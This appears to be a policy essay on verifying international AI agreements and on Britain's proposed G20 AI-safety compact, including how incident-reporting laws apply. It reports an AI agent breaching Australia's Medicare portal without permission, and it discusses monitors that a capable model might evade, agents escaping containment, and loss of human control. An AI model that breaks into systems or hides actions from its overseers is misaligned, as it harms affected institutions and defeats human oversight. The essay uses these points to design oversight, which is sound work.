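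The inspectors would need a computer that both governments trusted, because the records would contain some of the developer's most valuable secrets. They would also have to allow for tiny rounding differences between runs without letting a cheat exploit them.

Scher and Thiergart (2025) argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that physical access can often replace the ideal technical solutions, many of which aren't yet feasible. An inspector who is allowed to walk through a building at short notice doesn't need a perfect sensor in every chip. The United States and China could therefore start verifying an agreement before the ideal technology is ready, but only by admitting each other's experts to sites they regard as vital to national security. Better devices would help mainly by making inspections less intrusive.

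#### People on the inside

Evaluators who work inside a company can discover things that chips don't record, such as managers' decision to skip a test. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps its own inspectors at every operating nuclear power plant, and Amodei has proposed something similar for AI laboratories. But American evaluators inside OpenAI might not reassure China, since they would report to the American government. An international agreement would need foreign or neutral evaluators, or some way for China to repeat part of the American evaluators' work. Evaluators could also miss an undisclosed project at another site.

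A whistleblower could reveal that other site. Suppose 200 people know about a secret training run and each has a 1% chance of reporting it. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99^200, or 87%. If fear reduces each person's chance to 0.1%, the chance of at least one report falls to 18%. Whistleblowers are likely to be most useful in countries where the law protects them, and least useful where a government runs the secret project and can imprison anyone who talks. The reporting channels opened by the EU and promised in the Paris Call don't solve this problem, although an employee could still contact a foreign government.

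National intelligence agencies can monitor an agreement without the other side's permission. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit certain missiles and promised not to interfere with each other's satellites, which could photograph missile silos. Satellites can also find data centres, and agencies can track equipment purchases and intercept messages.

But intelligence agencies can miss a great deal. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly expanded its weapons programme, which it hid in civilian laboratories. Western governments began to understand the programme's size only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of the institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. An AI project that rents ordinary office space and uses computers in a legitimate data centre could be just as hard to recognise from outside. Agencies are also sometimes wrong,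 as they were about Iraq's weapons in 2003, and they often can't publish their evidence without exposing a source.

#### Putting the methods together

Several methods together could reach the one-half threshold from the two-state example even if each falls short alone. Suppose chip accounting has a 30% chance of catching a particular violation, inspections 25%, evaluators and whistleblowers 20% each, and intelligence 15%. If these chances are independent, at least one method would catch it about 71% of the time.

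The five methods may not be independent. A government that keeps a cluster out of the chip register will probably also keep inspectors away from it and choose its staff carefully. If the methods tend to fail together, the true figure could be close to 30%, the figure for the best single method. The 71% also doesn't account for how long detection takes, and a whistleblower who comes forward after the model is finished may be too late.

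How hard an agreement is to verify also depends on what it limits. Most of the methods inspectors would need to check a cap on the number of chips in declared data centres already exist. To check a ban on training models with a particular dangerous ability, inspectors would also have to examine the models and find any that the developer hadn't declared. Amodei's suggestion to start with small agreements and then build systems to verify them makes sense because the United States and China could practise on rules where a mistake would matter less.

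### What middle powers could do alone

Middle powers are states such as Britain, Canada, France and Japan that have diplomatic weight but can't set the course of frontier AI by themselves. They can't stop an American or Chinese company from training a model, but they buy a lot of AI and make some of the equipment used to produce it.

Market access is probably the most practical source of leverage for countries other than the United States and China. The EU, Britain, Japan, Canada, South Korea and Australia together have more than 750 million people and an economy about as large as America's. Suppose complying with a new testing rule costs a developer $200 million a year. If Britain imposed the rule alone and the developer made $150 million in profit there, it would save money by leaving. If a group of countries where it made $2 billion in profit imposed the rule together, complying would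 be more profitable than leaving. The EU already has such a rule, so the others could gain most by asking for something close to it.

Governments are also large buyers. Public purchasing accounts for about an eighth of national income in OECD countries, though AI is only a small part of it. Health services and tax offices could agree to buy models only from developers that report serious incidents within a few days and let a shared group of institutes test their models before release. They could write these conditions into contracts without waiting for a new law. The contracts could also cover incidents with models the developer hasn't released, which would help with failures like those of July. The conditions wouldn't bind companies that don't want government customers, or the publisher of a free open-weight model.

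The chip supply chain seems to be the strongest source of leverage for countries other than the United States and China. ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only company that makes the most advanced chip-printing machines, and it relies on German optics. Japanese companies supply essential chemicals and equipment, and South Korean companies make most of the fast memory that AI chips need. Together these countries could slow the growth of AI everywhere.

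They are unlikely to do so, because they would hurt some of their most successful companies and antagonise the ally that protects them. ASML also makes the light source for its best machines in San Diego, which gives the American government legal power over those machines. A more realistic plan would be for manufacturers in Taiwan, South Korea and Japan to record where their products go. This would give the coalition the beginnings of a chip register even if America and China refused to set one up, though it wouldn't cover chips made entirely in China.

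Middle powers could also share the work of testing. AISI took five months to build one cyber test, and a smaller country could contribute to the next one instead of starting its own. Middle powers don't need permission to test open-weight models, including Chinese ones. Those models could also serve as a fallback if Washington cut off access again, though their lag could be a serious problem for cyber defenders.

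#### The strongest doubts

The coalition would have the least influence over the most worrying work, which takes place inside laboratories before there is a product to sell. It could refuse to buy from companies that keep evaluators out, but the companies' home government could order them not to let evaluators in. In September OpenAI and Anthropic put the White House's request ahead of their arrangement with Britain, and there is little reason to think they would put a group of foreign customers first.

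Washington could also retaliate with tariffs or by restricting access to models. Most of the likely members depend on American cloud services, and several depend on American troops. In Shenzhen, Trump repeated his opposition to global AI rules, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). A country that hoped to attract an American data centre could leave the coalition for a better deal, and each departure would make the remaining market less valuable to developers.

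The 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines is a useful comparison, because more than 160 states joined it without the United States, Russia or China. Its members have destroyed over 50 million mines, and even the United States has hardly used such mines since 1991. Middle powers can therefore change international norms without the consent of the largest states. But Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states left the treaty in late 2025 and early 2026 because they feared an attack by Russia, which had kept its mines. Middle powers that limited their own AI systems could face the same pressure. Shared tests and incident reports would be easier to sustain, because they don't require a country to give up anything it might need to defend itself.

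## Britain's plan for the G20 in 2027

Shared tests and incident reports are also the most practical parts of the agreement Britain wants from the G20. On 30 November 2026 Andy Burnham told MPs that he hoped to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety during Britain's presidency. So far it consists of four broad principles he calls guardrails. The AI Security Institute (AISI) can help turn these principles into technical standards, but G20 texts need consensus, so any member can block one.

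### The letter and the four guardrails

The day before Burnham appeared before MPs, AISI's two directors wrote to him about AI systems that help build their successors. The government released the letter, de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), on the afternoon of the hearing. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quotes its main points. The directors thought that self-improvement without human involvement had "come a lot closer in recent months", and they knew of no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would work on much more capable systems. They believed that AI's abilities could outpace people's ability to control them, though they wrote that they "remain highly uncertain", and Burnham's phrase, a "dangerous tipping point", sounds more certain.

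AISI has firmer evidence about cyberattacks. According to *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (Woollacott, 2026), it had found that the length of the cyber tasks AI could complete alone was doubling every eight months. By February the doubling time had fallen below five months, and the strongest models released since then are improving faster still. If the length doubles every five months, it will grow more than fivefold in the year before the Manchester summit. A standard that names particular tests in January could therefore be out of date by the time leaders sign it. But this trend doesn't show that people are losing control of the models, because a model can be good at breaking into networks and still follow instructions.

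Burnham was also responding to a cyberattack that had forced services at the Department for Work and Pensions offline the week before. He thought AI tools had helped the attackers, though the investigation was ongoing. He said Britain had seen more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. Some of that rise may reflect investigators looking harder for signs of AI.

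The Prime Minister's Office set out the four guardrails on the same day:

- **Control.** AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- **Openness.** Developers tell governments and the public what they know about the risks, and report incidents quickly.
- **Independent checks.** Outside experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- **Public benefit.** AI helps science and medicine and stays out of the hands of "bad actors".

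Burnham presented the Compact as a response to self-improving AI and wants nations to "draw a line in the sand", but he has not yet proposed a specific limit. None of the guardrails specifies what a developer must do before letting a model help build the next one.

He will chair a new Cabinet committee on AI, which could help settle the disagreements between ministers that have held up British policy. In his announcement, he offered other countries AISI's expertise but didn't set aside any of the £700 million from the Budget and the last spending review for testing there. The institute has a little over 100 technical staff, so lending five people to each of ten governments would take up nearly half of them.

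### From Miami to Manchester

G20 leaders are due to meet in Miami on 14 and 15 December 2026 (Global Governance Media, *G20 USA The Miami Summit*, 2026) and in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027 (Cabinet Office, *Manchester to host world leaders at the 2027 G20 Summit*, 2026).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 December 2026 | Britain is due to publish a National Cyber Action Plan |
| Before 14 December 2026 | AISI is due to publish proposals for international standards |
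| 14–15 December 2026 | G20 summit in Miami |
| Later in December 2026 | Britain takes over the presidency |
| 1 January 2027 | New York's and Illinois's frontier AI laws take effect |
| 23 November 2027 | End of the year that Guterres gave governments to develop a global framework |
| 27–28 November 2027 | G20 summit in Manchester |

The AI Security Institute (AISI) doesn't appear to have published its proposals by 4 December. The closest document is its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, dated 12 October 2026. In it, AISI set out the practices it thought developers most urgently needed. It hoped these could later inform formal standards, but said it was "not seeking to mandate requirements". The Dumfries House Principles, which several companies accepted in early December, don't fulfil Burnham's promise either, because they are the companies' own pledges.

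Even if AISI publishes on Monday 7 December, other governments will have only a week to study the proposals before the Miami summit. Britain can realistically present them there and ask for comments, but it can't expect anyone to adopt them.

The hosts may not give the subject much time anyway. *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’* (Patrick, 2026) reported claims that the United States had hollowed out the agenda. *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern* (Stan, 2026) reported that the United States also planned to press members not to set up new AI oversight bodies. In September, it won support at Chapel Hill for a light-touch approach. Burnham could agree not to set up new bodies and still seek common standards, because existing national bodies could apply them.

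### Making the guardrails testable

A wording is testable if two people with the same evidence would usually agree on whether a developer had complied. The guardrails are too vague to be testable, which is normal at the start of a negotiation. Britain now needs wordings that are precise enough to check and that other governments will still accept.

Human control has the widest support. The developers that signed the Paris Call promised to build ways to stop their models, even during training, and Xi has called for keeping AI under human control. But the American administration would object if foreigners gained a right to stop an American company's training run. Publishers of open-weight models would object to any rule that covered copies they don't control.

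A testable rule might require a developer to be able to stop every copy of a frontier model on the computers it controls within ten minutes. The developer would have to prove this twice a year in a drill, at a time an outsider chose. To test whether the developer would notice a problem, an outside team could secretly plant 200 forbidden actions in the records of the developer's agents. If the developer's monitors caught all 200, the testers could be 95% confident that the monitors would miss fewer than about 1.5% of similar actions. But a capable model might hide its actions better than the testers hid theirs.

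Neither rule would deal with self-improvement. To address it, the G20 could ask developers to let outsiders test a much stronger model before using it to build the next one. This is close to the 60- to 90-day wait that Dario Amodei has proposed. Inspectors could check the dates fairly easily, but governments would have to agree on what "much stronger" means. Washington and Beijing would each worry that the other's companies were ignoring the wait.

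Independent checks will probably cause the most argument. The Call for Control and the EU's AI Act support them more firmly than the Paris Call does. The US wants its own agencies to see new models first, and China hasn't offered to let foreigners test its unreleased models.

One possible rule would require developers to give an outside tester the model, with and without its safeguards, at least 20 working days before release. The developer could not choose the tester or block publication of a summary of the findings. The United States and China might accept this if each could appoint the testers for its own companies, but other governments would then have less reason to trust the results. A compromise would let a second government repeat a few of the tests.

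The guardrail on public benefit combines two aims that need separate rules. Almost every government supports using AI for medicine, and the New Delhi Declaration already backs voluntary projects to share tools and skills. To make the commitment to sharing testable, G20 members could each promise a set number of hours of computing time for researchers in poorer countries by the end of 2028.

Keeping AI away from "bad actors" will meet more resistance, since anyone can download an open-weight model. China and many developing countries value such models because no foreign government can withdraw them. A narrower rule could require companies that host frontier models to verify a customer's identity before removing safeguards on biology or cyber work, though it wouldn't cover models that customers run on their own computers.

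The openness guardrail is the easiest to turn into a rule because several jurisdictions already require incident reports. But their laws differ so much that a recent case is more useful than a list of deadlines for showing what a common rule would have to do.

### Who had to report the Medicare breach?

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government learned of it only in September. Its prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026).

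A quicker warning would have helped even though the damage was small. Until officials knew how the agent had got in, they couldn't rule out that others were using the same route.

California requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and New York will require reports within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). The table compares those rules with the EU's and Britain's.

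| Law | Deadline | Who receives the report | Would it have applied to the Medicare breach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services | Probably not. It was in force, but the breach doesn't seem to meet its definition of an incident |
| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident happened | A state office for AI in the Department of Financial Services | No. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, and its definition is close to California's |
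| EU AI Act, with the Code of Practice | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cyber breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Possibly. The duty was in force, but the Commission could not yet enforce it |
| Current British law | None for AI developers as such; usually 72 hours for organisations that suffer a serious data breach or run a disrupted essential service | The data protection regulator or the regulator for that service | No |

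California's SB 53 defines a critical safety incident narrowly. The theft of a model or a loss of control over one counts only if somebody is killed or injured. Harm from a catastrophe also counts, but a catastrophe means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The only other category is a model deceiving its own developer to get round its controls, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Unless the agent did something of that kind, OpenAI had no duty under the law to report the breach. New York's shorter deadline wouldn't have helped, because a deadline applies only to incidents that must be reported.

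The European duty is broader, and a cyberattack would most naturally fall under its five-day deadline. But the agent broke into an Australian system, so OpenAI could argue that the breach didn't cause the kind of serious harm that the AI Act covers. If OpenAI hadn't yet released the model, it could also rely on the exemption for research.

British law places its main reporting duties on the organisation that was attacked. After the attack on Hugging Face, a parliamentary committee asked ministers what reporting requirements covered such incidents and whether they were adequate, according to a letter on the UK Parliament website. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would shorten the deadline for reporting serious attacks to 24 hours, but an organisation can't report an intrusion it hasn't noticed. The bill also doesn't yet cover government departments such as the one attacked in November,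 and ministers have promised only to review whether it should.

None of these laws would have required OpenAI to tell Australia. Even if all four had applied, the reports would have gone to officials in Sacramento, New York, Brussels and London, and Australia would have had to rely on those officials to pass on the news.

### What a common rule would have to define

A G20 rule on incident reports would need to settle at least five questions:

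- **What counts as an incident?** It should include any case in which an agent enters a computer system without permission or escapes from an environment meant to contain it, whether or not anyone is hurt. It should also cover models in training.
- **When does the clock start?** A deadline that runs from discovery gives a company a reason not to look too closely. The rule could start the clock when the company has reasonable grounds for suspicion, and require it to check its agents' records at least once a week.
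- **Who must hear about it?** The developer should tell its own government and the government of any country where an affected system is located.
- **What must the first report contain?** It should identify the system, the model and the time, and explain how to stop any further access. The full explanation can come later.
- **What may governments do with the report?** They should keep technical details secret until the owner of the system has fixed the weakness. Developers will report more readily if an honest first report can't be used as the sole evidence for a fine.

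If OpenAI had discovered the Medicare breach on 1 July, an invented date, a 72-hour deadline would have meant that Australia knew by 4 July, at least eight weeks earlier than it did. If OpenAI had discovered the breach only in September, it could have met every deadline in the table and still left Australia uninformed for about three months. In that case, weekly checks would have been the most important part of the rule.

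A broad definition could also produce too many reports. If a company's agents carried out 10 million tasks a day and one in a million entered a system without permission, the company would file ten reports a day. Governments could limit the 72-hour rule to cases involving public bodies, essential services or agents that are still active. Companies could report the rest once a month.

Warning foreign governments directly has a good precedent in nuclear safety. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, the Soviet Union said nothing in public for two days, and staff at a Swedish nuclear plant raised the alarm when they detected the radiation. By September, governments had agreed on a treaty that requires a state to notify any country that its nuclear accident may affect. The Soviet Union signed it despite its intense rivalry with the United States. In one respect, AI incidents need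 such a rule even more, because a country may have no way to detect them as Sweden detected the radiation.

Some governments would still object. The United States may not want an American company to describe a powerful new hacking method to a foreign government, and China treats much information about its networks as secret. But the two countries have already agreed to a channel for warning each other about AI incidents, so they can't easily oppose the principle. Australia belongs to the G20 and would be a natural ally for Britain. Britain therefore probably has a better chance of getting a precise promise on incident reporting than on any other guardrail.

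### Gordon Brown's G20

Burnham compares his plan with the response to the 2008 financial crisis, when governments agreed on common principles through the G20 and then applied them at home. "That is the kind of approach we need now", he told the United Nations in September, according to *UK to champion global AI rulebook during G20 presidency* (Koopman, 2026). Gordon Brown, then Britain's prime minister, chaired the G20 leaders' meeting in London on 2 April 2009.

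The leaders there announced a $1.1 trillion package, much of it for the International Monetary Fund, and set up the Financial Stability Board. They also agreed to extend regulation to all important financial institutions. Experts then worked out the details, and by the end of 2010 governments had agreed on stricter rules for how much capital banks must hold. None of this required a treaty, which is the most encouraging part of the comparison for Burnham.

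Brown had several advantages that Burnham lacks. By April 2009 the financial crisis had already hurt every country at the summit, whereas AI incidents have so far done most G20 members very little harm. The United States also wanted a deal in 2009. President George W. Bush had called the first G20 leaders' summit in November 2008, and Barack Obama continued the work in London. But Burnham has to persuade a president who told the UN that America would "encourage" AI, "not rein it in".

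Governments also had far more power over the banks than they have over AI companies. Many banks needed public money to survive, and regulators could already give them orders. The leading AI companies have plenty of investors, and Britain has postponed the bill that would give it similar powers over them.

Countries also had different incentives in 2009. When one spent more to revive its own economy, it bought more from its neighbours, so they gained as well. But if a country slows down its AI companies, its rivals may gain by doing the opposite. Incident reporting mostly avoids this problem.

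Even with Brown's advantages, governments were slow to apply what they had agreed. Britain put off most of the final set of bank capital rules until January 2027, more than 17 years after the London summit.

### What supporters and doubters expect

Burnham told reporters in September that Britain could do something "very significant" on AI, according to *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026). In *How the UK should push for safer AI*, Krasodomski (2026) of Chatham House, a London think tank, also argues that Britain can use its presidency to lead on global guardrails, but only if it gets the United States and China on board.

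A Politico analysis was more doubtful. Pagoulatos (2026), in *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, summarised it for the Greek news site Enikos and described serious diplomatic risks between the two powers, disagreements inside the British government and very little time. The headline calls Burnham's plan a "coalition of the willing", which suggests an agreement among fewer countries than the whole G20.

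A calculation with invented percentages illustrates why Burnham might prefer one. The G20 has 21 members, counting the EU and the African Union. Suppose the United States and China each have a 40% chance of accepting a precise text, and each of the other 19 has a 95% chance. If they decide independently, the chance that all 21 accept is about 6%. If the United States and China were certain to accept, that chance would rise to 38%, and probably higher in practice, because the others would feel more pressure to join. This supports Krasodomski's view that the two largest powers matter most.

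All 21 members could more easily accept the four guardrails roughly as they stand. This is the most likely result in Manchester, and it would give Burnham a signed text without requiring much of any developer. Britain could then seek firmer promises from a smaller group, perhaps including Australia, Canada, Japan and the EU. That group could use access to its markets as leverage without waiting for the United States, though the US government could still ask American companies not to cooperate.

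Barker (2026), in *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, thinks the timetable could "shift dramatically", given how much has changed in Burnham's first four months in office. In July, Burnham needed persuading to give AI its own Cabinet minister, according to Pagoulatos. Another attack like the one on the Department for Work and Pensions, especially one that hit several countries at once, could bring the negotiations forward by creating some of the urgency that Brown had in 2009.
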